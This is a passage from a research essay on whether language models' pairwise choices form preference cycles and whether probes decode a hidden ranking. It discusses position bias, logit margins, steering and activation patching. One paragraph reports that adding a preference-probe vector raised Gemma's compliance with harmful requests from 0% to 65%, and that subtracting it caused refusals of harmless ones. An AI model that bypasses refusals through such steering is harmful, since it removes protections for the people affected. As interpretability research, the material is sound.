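The tokens the probe reads also matter. Gilg and colleagues present tentative evidence that Gemma has already stored its choice at the marker that closes the user's message, partly as a position to pick and partly as a particular task. A probe at that marker could reproduce a cycle perfectly by reading the model's answers. Reading the tokens that describe each option avoids the most obvious form of this problem, but the second option's tokens might already reflect the result of the comparison. If the values decoded from those tokens were cyclic, that would show that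 they depend on the pair, but not whether the model values the options that way or has begun to form its answer.

### Probes that can represent a cycle

A probe can also predict cycles from options read separately if it gives each option more than one number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this for reward models in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. In the simplest version, each reply is a point on a circle, and the score for x over y is the sine of the angle from x round to y. If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the angle from each to the next is 120°, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of 0.87, or about a 70% chance of winning. On a set of cyclic preferences that Zhang and colleagues built, a model of this type was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing.

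A single circle can't represent a cycle alongside an option that beats all three members. An option on the circle beats only those within the next half-turn, and three points that form a cycle never fit into half a circle. Extra dimensions help, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that for any fixed number of them, some cycle leaves no room for such an option. It therefore adds an ordinary score per reply to the circular part:

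score for x over y = r(x) − r(y) + cyclic part

This form suits preference probes, since most of a model's choices fit a ranking and only a few triads may be cyclic. But *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* trains the language model together with the scoring functions, whereas a probe study would have to leave the model unchanged. Otherwise, the cycles could come from the new training.

A probe that can represent cycles can also report cycles that the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough dimensions, their method can reproduce any pattern of pairwise scores among a fixed set of options, so success on the training triads would not show that the model has cycles. The test has to use cyclic triads that the probe has not seen. A probe with one number per option gets only one or two of the three choices in a cycle right, so its accuracy on these triads can't exceed 67%, while a pair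 probe can reach 100%. Average accuracy over all pairs is much less sensitive to this difference. If 1% of triads are cyclic, the best single ranking might be wrong on as few as 0.33% of pairs, which is smaller than the uncertainty in Kirin's comparison.

Holding out triads is not enough, however. Each pair in the triad A, B, C also forms a triad with any fourth option D, and a formula that Singh and Davidov use implies that the cyclic sums for these three triads add up to the sum for A, B and C. If a probe were trained on those three, the training data would already contain the information needed to work out the held-out sum, which is Kirin's splitting mistake in another form. For the 100 tasks that Gilg and colleagues compared in full, the 161,700 triads contain only 4,851 independent cyclic sums. Researchers should therefore hold out whole options, so that no option in a test triad appears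 in training.

This requires many cyclic triads, which are rare on varied lists. Gambles like those Song and colleagues used are a more promising source, because cycles among them are common in some models and researchers can generate new gambles by changing the odds and payoffs.

If a pair probe clearly exceeded 67% on new cyclic triads, the activations would contain information that predicts the cycle and that any single ranking leaves out. That would be evidence against treating the ranking as a complete account of the model's preferences, but it would not show that the cycle comes from the model's values. For example, the model might avoid answers containing certain words, and a pair probe could learn to predict this from the words alone. Training the same probe on representations from a text encoder and from an untrained network would help rule this out.

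A failure to exceed 67% would be harder to interpret. The cycle might arise only when the model processes both options together, or the probe might be too weak to detect it. Researchers could test the probe's sensitivity by deliberately creating a cycle, for instance by training a model to follow Tversky's threshold rule, and running the same analysis on it. If the probe missed that cycle, its failure to find one in an ordinary model would not be evidence that the model lacks one.

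## Comparing probes, output probabilities and choices

A conflict between a decoded ranking and a model's choices is not enough to show that the model has a hidden ordering. The model computes logits from its activations before it produces an answer. If the logit margins already follow the decoded ranking, the ordering is not hidden, because researchers could have found it without a probe.

### A model that always answered yes

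In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested whether a correct judgement in a model's activations carried through to its answers. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half were copies made invalid by one change of meaning, usually a negation. The model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time.

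Given a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, a linear probe on the model's activations scored the valid one higher 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a logical structure absent from its training set. A count of words shared with the premises was right 76% of the time, and a text encoder 64%.

The logit margin between YES and NO is also a weighted sum of activations, but its weights come from the model's output layer. The margin was higher for the valid conclusion 89% of the time, so most of the information had reached the output. The model still always answered YES because every margin was above zero, the point at which the answer changes. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

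Villuri and colleagues then moved the threshold, counting an answer as YES only if the margin exceeded about 2.9. They chose the threshold using 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Counting the half of the prompts with the highest margins as YES worked equally well.

In larger models, the margins ranked the conclusions almost as well as the probe did:

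| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy after moving the threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin ranks a valid conclusion higher | 88.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Probe ranks a valid conclusion higher | 96.4% | 98.9% | 98.9% |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Its margins were unaffected.

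Showing the 0.6B model four worked examples had about the same effect as moving the threshold. The average margin fell almost to zero, accuracy rose to about 81%, and ranking the conclusions by margin gave a similar order to before. When the model wrote out its reasoning, accuracy reached 90%, higher than any threshold on the original margins could achieve, so the reasoning probably added computation.

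### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three ways a model's answers can be uninformative. In miscalibration, the margins rank the cases well, but an offset puts all the margins on the same side of the threshold. In concealment, a probe separates the cases but the margins do not, so no adjustment to the output can recover the judgement. In absence, neither the probe nor the margins separate the cases.

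The 0.6B model's failure on the logic task was mostly miscalibration, with a little concealment. A second task tested whether the method could also detect when the model lacked the answer. The model judged whether an ant would end up at a given position after a series of moves on a grid. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not reveal whether it was false. On paths of four to six moves, the model again always answered YES, but the margins ranked true positions higher only 54% of the time and the probe 58%. On shorter paths, which the model could partly follow, the figures were 59% and 70%.

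The three regimes can be restated for a cyclic triad:

| Regime | Answers with each pair in one order | Margins averaged over both orders | Ordering in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | cyclic | transitive | present |
| Concealment | cyclic | cyclic | present |
| Absence | cyclic | cyclic | absent |

Miscalibration is a performance error, and the absence of an ordering is a capacity failure. Concealment is a performance error only if the hidden ordering is the model's own evaluation and something interferes with its use. Averaging the margins identifies miscalibration but can't distinguish concealment from absence. Neither can a probe that assigns one number to each option, because it produces a ranking in both cases. The probe on the ant task could be wrong because each position was true or false, but a cyclic triad has no correct ranking to check a probe against.

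The probe and the margin also have to be read from the same prompt. Villuri and colleagues did this, so any difference between the two arose between the probed activations and the output. Preference probes are usually applied to each option in a separate prompt, so a disagreement with the margin may only mean that the model evaluates an option differently when another is present. To find concealment, a study would need to decode values from the two-option prompts and show that they stay consistent around the triad while the margins form a cycle.

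### A cycle caused by a position bonus

As in the earlier example of position bias, suppose that the model adds a bonus to the margin in favour of whichever option comes first. Here the bonus is 0.5, and options A, B and C have utilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0:

| Order shown | Margin for the first option | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | A |
| B, C | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | B |
| C, A | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 | C |
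| B, A | −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4 | B |
| C, B | −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4 | C |
| A, C | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | A |

The first three prompts produce a cycle, and the last three reverse every choice. Averaged over both orders, the margins are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C and 0.2 for A over C, which equal the differences in utility.

The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) states that averaging logits over positions exactly removes position bias if each logit is the sum of a term for the option and a term for its position. The report calls this additive model an approximation, since the options can influence one another in the prompt.

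Averaging margins is much more efficient than averaging answers when the bonus is large. With a bonus of 5 instead of 0.5, the model would choose A over B 99.4% of the time when A came first and 0.7% of the time when it came second. The average is 50.07%, and distinguishing that from 50% would take about 60,000 sampled answers, whereas averaging the two margins gives the difference of 0.1 directly.

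A study that shows each pair in only one order can estimate the position bonus but can't test whether there is one. *DIAL* (2026) adds a position effect to the Bradley-Terry model and works out when the data can separate it from the options' scores. A triad shown as A–B, B–C and C–A meets the condition. The margins of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 average 0.5, which is the bonus, and the remainders are the utility differences. But the statistical model has three unknowns, the bonus and two independent utility differences, so it would fit any three margins perfectly. A language model with no position bias and a real cycle of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 would appear to have the same bonus and utilities. Showing each pair in the reverse order distinguishes the two language models, because the one with a real cycle keeps choosing the same options.

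Some position effects survive averaging. If the bonus for coming first depends on the option but not on its rival, it changes each option's average score by a fixed amount. Suppose C gets a bonus of 1.1 whenever it comes first, while the other options still get 0.5. The averaged margins then rank C above A and A above B, which is the wrong order but not a cycle. Now suppose C gets the larger bonus only when its rival is A. Then C beats A, A beats B and B beats C, each by an average of 0.1. A position effect can therefore explain a cycle in averaged margins only if it depends on both options.

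The same applies to other biases. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) discusses models that favour longer or more elaborate answers, and notes that this bias is hard to separate from the quality of the answers. If a model always subtracts the same amount for an unpleasant word, researchers may mistake the penalty for low utility, but the penalty cannot create a cycle.

Labels can cause a different problem by reversing the margins, which no threshold can fix. In some versions of the logic task, Villuri and colleagues had models answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one order of the labels, the 4B model's margins ranked the valid conclusion higher only 3% of the time. If this happened to a preference question in only one of its two orders, averaging the two orders would cancel the utilities along with the position bonus, and small irrelevant effects would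 decide the result. Choice experiments often use such letters, so researchers should check that the margins follow the options when the labels change.

### Where randomness enters a choice

When a model answers a fixed prompt with a single token, its activations and logits are the same every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. The randomness comes from the software sampling the token. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that this sampling is equivalent to adding an independent random number to each logit and choosing the largest total. The temperature sets the size of the random numbers, and their distribution gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

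The noise in such a formula might come from the valuation itself when a person chooses, as Kurtz-David and colleagues concluded from brain scans. When a language model gives a single-token answer, the noise comes from sampling the token after the model has computed the logits. The logits already give the exact probability of each answer, so asking again produces another sample but no new evidence about the valuation.

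Sampling can therefore produce accidental cycles when researchers count answers, but it cannot produce a cycle in the averaged margins.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found some cycles in averaged margins. The study could read margins directly from its seven open models, and all of them except Llama 3.1 70B had cycles. Qwen3-8B had the most, though no more than eight among 180 triads. Neither sampling noise nor a constant position bonus can explain these cycles. The study doesn't report how large the margins in them were. If the margins were close to zero, a slight effect of the particular pair would be enough to produce a cycle.

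Logits from a single prompt are always transitive, because each option has one logit. Showing A, B and C together would therefore produce a consistent ranking whether or not the pairwise choices form a cycle. That ranking may not match the pairwise preferences. When the study added a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two, the margin between those two changed in every model.

The source of the randomness also matters for theories that attribute several preference orderings to a language model. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) uses a mixture model in which a person, an animal or a language model randomly draws a transitive ordering for each response. A language model that answers with one token can't make such a draw, so any switch between orderings must come from something in the prompt, such as its wording, the order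 or labels of the options, or which options are paired.

The mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted to Gemma 3 12B's answers to the car dilemmas has about two orderings. The model answers without a separate reasoning stage, so each pair of options has essentially one fixed margin for each combination of wording and order. Within these combinations, its choices typically fell short of strong stochastic transitivity by 8.6 percentage points more than expected from identical noise. A switch between wordings cannot explain this excess. The mixture may still describe the probabilities well, but if there are several orderings, which one applies must depend partly on the pair of options.

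In models that reason before answering, each sampled word becomes part of the input for the next, so two runs on the same prompt can reach the answer with different activations. The reasoning might focus on the old woman's vulnerability in one run and on the athlete's youth in another. It may also state the decision before the run ends, and the last margin then mostly reflects that statement. Researchers would have to sample many complete runs and compare the decoded values within each run.

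### Answers that models encode but do not give

For other questions, internal activations are more informative than output probabilities. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact by how often it scores correct answers above incorrect ones. Villuri and colleagues report that scores based on internal activations revealed 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than scores based on output probabilities. For 9% of questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

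Moving a threshold cannot close this gap, because it would not change how the answers rank. But the probability of a written answer also depends on how common its wording is, and different phrasings of the same answer split its probability. The result therefore shows that the usual output scores miss some information, but the output may still contain it.

Such gaps can also come from the method. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, probes seemed to predict which conclusions were correct, but ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted this as well or better. Using keywords to label conclusions as correct also made the probes look more successful than they were. A probe's predictions should therefore be compared with predictions from the visible text as well as from the logits, though these findings do not explain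 the result in *Inside-Out*.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes to identify what a request requires, such as looking something up, doing a calculation or changing a booking. For four models, the probes got all three parts of the classification right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. The models did substantially worse when asked to classify the requests in words. On requests with misleading wording, the probes also beat text-only classifiers by about 20 percentage points or more. However, the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompts gave the models only four examples. Part of the gap between the probes and the models' own answers may therefore exist because the probes had learned the researchers' categories better.

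Preference probes have the same advantage. A probe trained on thousands of utilities may predict a model's general pattern of choices better than the answer to one awkwardly worded question does, even if the model never uses the information the probe reads.

A probe can also accurately detect something that has little to do with the model's answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), researchers planted an error in a calculation and had models continue from there. Probes detected the error with scores above 0.98 for all five models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they were near chance at predicting whether the error would lead to a wrong final answer. The researchers had predicted before the study that a signal lasting over several steps would predict failure, but they report that it did not.

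For preferences, the equivalent check is whether the model departs from the decoded ranking more often when two options have similar decoded utilities, as would be expected from noise or a small bias. If departures are equally common whatever the difference in utility, the probe may be reading something that the model doesn't use to choose.

Models discard a lot of information before they give a one-word answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an image contained a particular object. Probes could recover nearly everything about the scene from the activations, including the colours of objects that the question did not mention. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mostly contained information that affected the answer, such as how blurred the image was. Similarly, a probe could find an age ranking in the car dilemma that does not appear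 in the margins. Such a ranking would not be a hidden preference.

A model can compare options wrongly even when it knows the relevant facts about each one. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models a description that fitted two scientists, added a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which of the two was being described. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. In many of the errors, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to strong associations, such as the one between special relativity and Einstein, that override the deciding detail. An association could similarly reverse one choice in a triad without changing the model's evaluation of each option.

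There is some evidence that the comparison is also where cycles arise. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) had models score answers one at a time and used the probabilities of all the possible scores. Some ways of comparing these sets of probabilities can produce cycles, as with the unusual dice described earlier. In practice, they produced far fewer cycles than asking the models to compare answers directly. The study concerned judgements of quality, so the same may not hold for preferences.

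### Preferences have no answer key

In the logic task, each conclusion either follows or doesn't, so it makes sense to call the probe more accurate than the margin. But the choice between the athlete and the old woman has no correct answer. If researchers score a probe by how well it predicts the model's choice, the probe can never beat the margin from the same prompt, because the margin determines the probability of each answer. A probe that favours the option the model didn't choose has made a wrong prediction, unless there is independent reason to think the choice was a mistake.

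If human judgements are the standard, the gap that Maiya and colleagues found between label-free probes and the models' order-averaged comparisons is closer to concealment than to miscalibration, because averaging would have cancelled out a constant position bias. But a model's own preferences could reasonably differ from people's.

The model's behaviour in other formats is a better standard for its own preferences. Suppose the decoded ranking puts the athlete above the old woman, but the model chooses the old woman in the original format. If it favours the athlete when it scores each person separately, and also when it answers with a name instead of a letter or sees a paraphrase, the original format probably interferes with its choice. If it chooses the old woman in every format that compares the two directly, its preference more likely depends on the comparison, and the decoded ranking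 describes something other than that preference.

Preferences are easier to study than facts in one respect, because researchers can detect a position bonus without labels by swapping the two options. To set their threshold, Villuri and colleagues needed either labelled examples or the knowledge that half of the conclusions were valid. A threshold that worked for one wording of the logic question worked less well for others, so researchers should measure the position bonus separately for each wording.

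Preference probes also lack one sign that a model has computed a judgement, a sharp improvement in the probe's performance in the middle of the network. The probe in the logic task showed this improvement after doing little better than chance in the first few layers. Gilg and colleagues, however, found no distinct layer at which an evaluation emerged, and the direction their probes read did not settle until about layer 26. Early and late probes may therefore measure different things, so it would be worth checking whether they rank a cyclic triad in the same order.

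*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) concludes that researchers need cases in which the possible targets differ to find out what a probe measures. To check whether a probe measures age in the car dilemma, they would need people whose order by age differs from the model's order of preference in its other choices.

### Direct tests on cyclic triads

No published study appears to compare decoded orderings with choices on triads known to be cyclic. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier account of the project by Gilg and colleagues, reports that the probe predicted 77% of Gemma's choices between two tasks. Gilg and colleagues do not say whether any of the other 23% belonged to cycles.

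*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) examines how models represent order. In a small language model, the months of the year seemed to form a loop, which suggests that activations can represent a cyclic order. A linear probe would flatten such a loop into a line. The study lists direct probing of cyclic orders as future work.

The investments in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* would be a good place to start, because some of the order-averaged margins already form cycles and the models can be probed. Each investment has only two attributes, so researchers could also check whether a decoded ranking just reproduces the order of one attribute, as it might for a model that followed Tversky's threshold rule.

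## Interventions on the decoded value

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so even an accurate probe cannot show that the model uses the information it decodes. To test this, researchers change the activations while the model runs and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they replace some of the activations from one prompt with those from another. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the activations, often the weights of a probe. If a decoded ranking guides a model's choices, changing the decoded values should change the choices.

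### Information that a network contains but does not use

A network can contain information that has no effect on its answer, because no later step uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports an example in a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. The transformer divides an image into patches, computes a vector for each, and answers from a separate summary vector. In its final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from the vector of a single shape with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing that vector with one from an image with a different count did not change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that the summary vector has stopped taking in information from the patches by this stage.

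Interventions can also reveal influence that a probe alone would mostly miss. In the middle layers, a probe could only weakly decode the total count from a shape's vector. But when researchers replaced a square's vector in a one-shape image with the same square's vector from a two-shape image, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2.

An intervention can also fail even when the model uses the decoded value. The probe could read the count from the summary vector by the middle layers, but replacing that vector changed the answer only when done in the final layers. Before then, later layers may still have been adding information from the image patches, which would have overridden the change. The layer where a preference probe predicts best may therefore be a poor place to intervene.

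### Agents that choose worse than a probe

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for unused information in language models that make a series of decisions. Three models had to cross a grid of 25 cells with hidden obstacles in as few steps as possible. At each step, the prompt gave the model's position, the goal and every cell revealed so far, and the model picked a neighbouring cell. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal within 24 steps on 13% of the maps, and the other two did so on 55% and 58%. All three often moved back and forth between the same cells.

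Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. For each possible move, it predicted the length of the shortest remaining route to the goal, treating unrevealed cells as free. The probe ranked the best move first in at least 98% of states, while the models chose that move in only 41% to 64%. The probe was right and the model wrong in 34% to 58% of states, and the opposite happened in less than 2%. The probe also did well when an obstacle forced a detour, so it was not just measuring the straight-line distance to the goal.

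The gap also appeared in a simulated online shop, where the models chose which product to click on. Luo and colleagues estimated the value of each click by letting the model continue from it 40 times and averaging the rewards. The probe was right and the model wrong in 40% to 44% of states, while the model was right and the probe wrong in 8% to 13%.

They then tried to make the models use this information. Steering along the probe's direction had little effect when they scaled the vector to produce a given change in the decoded values. Larger vectors worked at some layers, but not consistently across tasks.

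The models may still use value despite the weak effect, because the best direction for reading a quantity can be a poor one for changing it. Suppose one number in the activations equals the value plus some irrelevant quantity, and a second number equals the irrelevant quantity alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which recovers the value exactly. Steering along the probe's weights therefore raises the first number and lowers the second by the same amount. If the later layers add the two numbers, these changes cancel and the choice stays the same. A natural increase in value raises only the first number, so it does affect the choice.

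Luo and colleagues therefore learned how activations change when value changes naturally. For the grid, they compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a cell was blocked or free, and learned which change in activations accompanies a given change in the decoded distances. Adding the corresponding vector moved the models towards the better action more consistently, mainly in later layers. Random vectors of the same size did not reproduce the pattern.

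When the probe picked the better move and the learned vector pushed the model towards it, success on 100 test maps rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. Some of this gain may come from another step, which replaced moves into known obstacles with the highest-scoring legal move. The learned vector may also encode more than value, because marking a cell as blocked gives the model information about an obstacle and also makes some routes longer. Luo and colleagues do not assume that only value changes.

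The grid result looks like a performance error, because the models often failed to follow the instruction even though they had the information they needed. But the study doesn't show what interfered. In addition, the probe's target was each move's value for the task, which the researchers could calculate from the map, rather than the model's own preference.

### Steering preferences

Gilg and colleagues tested whether changing a decoded preference changes a model's choice. They gave Gemma-3-27B a choice of two tasks, added the probe's weight vector to the activations for one task's description, and subtracted it from those for the other. At the largest strength they report, 6% of the activations' average length, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect. They chose this range of strengths after seeing the results, but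 the effect is too large for that to explain it.

The same vector steered choices under six persona prompts, and could make Damien Kross, the persona who enjoys cruelty, choose a benign task over a harmful one. Steering was most effective at layer 23, well before layer 32, where the probe best predicted preferences on new tasks.

In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted preferences even better than in Gemma, but steering had little effect. It moved choices by at most 6 percentage points at the six layers tested, compared with 94 in Gemma. Vectors up to 40 times larger raised this to no more than 17 points. The test used only ten pairs of tasks, so it is weak evidence that Qwen's choices don't depend on what the probe measures. Qwen also sends each token through only some of its components, which may make this kind of steering less effective. A vector learned from natural changes in preference,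 like the one Luo and colleagues used for value, might work better.

Even in Gemma, the direction is not necessary for choice. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from every token's activations, 98% to 99% of Gemma's choices stayed the same, even when the removal was at layer 23. Removing a random direction changed more choices, 4% to 25%. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma's choice depends on many other directions and that removing a random one may disrupt some of them. This is puzzling, because a random direction in 5,376 dimensions should overlap very little with any particular direction.

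More than one direction carries information about preferences. After removing the first probe's direction, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe, which followed the preferences of various personas almost as well, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58 for the first. They claim only that there is a direction that predicts and steers preferences, not that it is the only one. If researchers removed one such direction and a cycle persisted, the model might still be using the same ordering through another direction.

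The vector affects more than the choice between two tasks. Adding it throughout a harmful request raised Gemma's compliance from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made Gemma refuse some harmless requests. The vector could be making Gemma more willing to act on whatever text it is added to, which would lead Gemma to choose the steered task even if it normally compares tasks in some other way. Gilg and colleagues present evidence that the vector does not simply increase obedience to a persona prompt, but they acknowledge that it might make a task more salient.

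### Utilities as motives

If fitted utilities measure what a model wants, they might affect the quality of its work. To test this, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. The prompt said that the sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own utilities. Three other models judged the entries without being told which outcome was at stake.

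Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The models could have done better, because entries they wrote when told to try harder won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models also responded somewhat to what the sponsor would fund. When the sponsor would fund a harmful cause, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries written with no cause at stake.

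The result is evidence against treating fitted utilities as general motives, but a ranking can still guide choices without affecting effort. A translator may care which charity receives her fee and still translate every text equally well. The paper also describes earlier work by Slama and colleagues, which found that preferences predicted models' donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effect on task performance.

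The quality of these entries does not separate the top third of outcomes from the bottom third, so it cannot rank the three outcomes in a cyclic triad. If effort did increase with utility, researchers could use it to rank those outcomes without asking the model to choose between them.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

An intervention can succeed through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged. The network first computes three hidden numbers, x, 0 and x, then outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

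For an input of 1, the hidden numbers are 1, 0 and 1. For an input of 5, they are 5, 0 and 5. Copying the third number from the second run into the first changes the output from 1 to 5. Now suppose researchers leave the third number alone and instead patch along a direction that combines the first two equally. These two numbers sum to 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each to raise the sum by 4. The hidden numbers become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

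Both patches therefore have the same effect on the output. But the second patch takes the difference between the runs from a number that has no influence and uses it to change a number that is normally zero. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the small language model GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", GPT-2 normally continues with "Mary". They searched one component of the model for a direction that would make GPT-2 output "John" when they patched along that direction from a prompt with the first two names in reverse order. Patching along the direction they found reduced GPT-2's logit margin for the correct name by 47% on average, but patching the entire component slightly increased the margin. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the component's output,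 the reduction fell to 13.5%.

Makelov and colleagues contrast this with a direction in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to. Patching along that direction reduced the margin by 141%, enough to reverse it. After they removed the part of the direction that the relevant later components could not read, the reduction was still 128%. The direction also agreed with earlier findings about how GPT-2 keeps track of the names.

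### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They agree that such directions will be common, but regard them as facts about how networks distribute information. They also argue that the test for an illusion can reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues accept. In the tiny network, they take the direction of the third hidden number, remove the part that cannot affect the output, and patch along the rest. By their calculation, this raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

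That figure depends on the length of the remaining vector. The patching formula requires a vector of length one, and removing part of the direction leaves a shorter one. Rescaling it to length one before patching gives an output of 5. But the same procedure gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, so the test does not distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there, because redescribing the hidden numbers can make the two directions swap roles.

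The GPT-2 example does not depend on this calculation, but Wu and colleagues object that the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything relevant. They also point out that when a model is almost undecided, a tiny change in probability can halve its margin. But GPT-2 was far from undecided, as its average margin corresponded to odds of about 33 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to an answer, so one that halves the margin matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

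A second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is more open to criticism. Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction would probably not work for other facts.

Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. In that version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) keep the term "illusion" but say that the effect seems strongest when researchers fit a direction to few examples. They recommend working in the residual stream and checking a direction's role by means other than its effect on the output.

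Researchers disagree about whether these directions reflect a real structure in the network or one that the patch creates, and about how often they mislead researchers in practice. The first question matters less for a preference cycle, because a pathway that carries no information until someone patches it cannot have produced the model's original choices. Patching it therefore cannot show that those choices were failed attempts to follow the decoded ranking.

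### Why successful steering is not enough

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma in the residual stream, where this problem is less likely. But even there, steering shows only that changing the direction can alter a choice, not that the direction helps determine choices when the model isn't steered.

Suppose researchers raise the athlete's decoded value in the car dilemma until the model chooses him over the old woman. This could happen if the model had a ranking that some bias normally overrides. It could also happen if the model normally compared the two people by other attributes and a strong enough push along the probe's direction overrode that comparison. The steered choice would agree with the decoded ranking in both cases.

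A better test keeps the edit within the naturally occurring range and measures its effect on the logit margin. Suppose that, across ordinary pairs, the margin rises by about 1 for each increase of 1 in the gap between decoded values. If the gap causes this rise, an edit that widens the gap by 1 should also raise the margin by about 1. If the edit must be ten times larger to have that effect, most of the ordinary relationship probably comes from something else. The edit should also resemble a natural change in activations, because an edit along the probe's weights may be ineffective even when the model uses the value.

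### Removing the suspected interference

If a cycle is a performance error, removing whatever causes the error should make the choices follow the decoded ranking. Researchers can change the prompt to remove a bias towards a position or a letter. If the bias is inside the model, such as an aversion to a particular word, they could find a direction that represents the word and remove it from the activations.

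The result needs a baseline because reversing any one of the three choices makes them transitive, and one of the three possible reversals produces the decoded order. If the intervention made the model answer all three questions at random, it would produce the decoded order one time in eight. Researchers should therefore choose the suspected factor in advance, test it on many cyclic triads, and compare the results with those from removing other directions that have a similar overall effect on the model's choices.

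Even a clear success might have another explanation. In the earlier example of Tversky's threshold rule, an employer decides by intelligence when two applicants differ enough in it, and otherwise by experience. If a model followed this rule and researchers removed its information about intelligence, it would always choose the more experienced applicant. A probe that decoded experience would then seem to have found the model's true ranking, and intelligence would seem to have merely interfered with it.

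A factor counts as interference only if it has no bearing on how the model evaluates the options. A preference for the letter "A" clearly qualifies. For less obvious factors, researchers could test whether the effect persists when the answer format changes. Intelligence would probably still matter if the employer rated each applicant separately, whereas a format bias should disappear.

### Swapping decoded values

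Researchers could also exchange two decoded values within a cyclic triad. In the hypothetical car dilemma, the athlete's value is 1.4, the executive's 0.9 and the old woman's 0.2. Suppose that the model uses these values, but that something about pairing the athlete with the old woman adds 2.0 to the margin in her favour. The researchers then edit the activations in every prompt so that the athlete has the old woman's value and she has his:

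| Margin | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete over executive | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Executive over old woman | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Old woman over athlete | −1.2 + 2.0 = 0.8 | 1.2 + 2.0 = 3.2 |

Before the swap, the choices form a cycle. Afterwards, the model chooses the old woman over both others and the executive over the athlete, matching the new decoded order. The choice between the old woman and the athlete does not change, but its margin grows by 2.4.

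That margin is important because a model following the threshold rule would show the same pattern of choices. In the earlier example, applicants A, B and C have experience scores of 3, 2 and 1, and the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If researchers swapped the experience scores of A and C, the model would choose C over B and B over A but still choose C over A, so the cycle would disappear here too. But under the threshold rule, intelligence alone decides between A and C, so swapping their experience scores should leave that margin unchanged.

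However, an unchanged margin would not rule out a performance error. A strong association might override the decoded values completely instead of adding a fixed amount to the margin. In that case, the margin should respond to the values once researchers remove the association.

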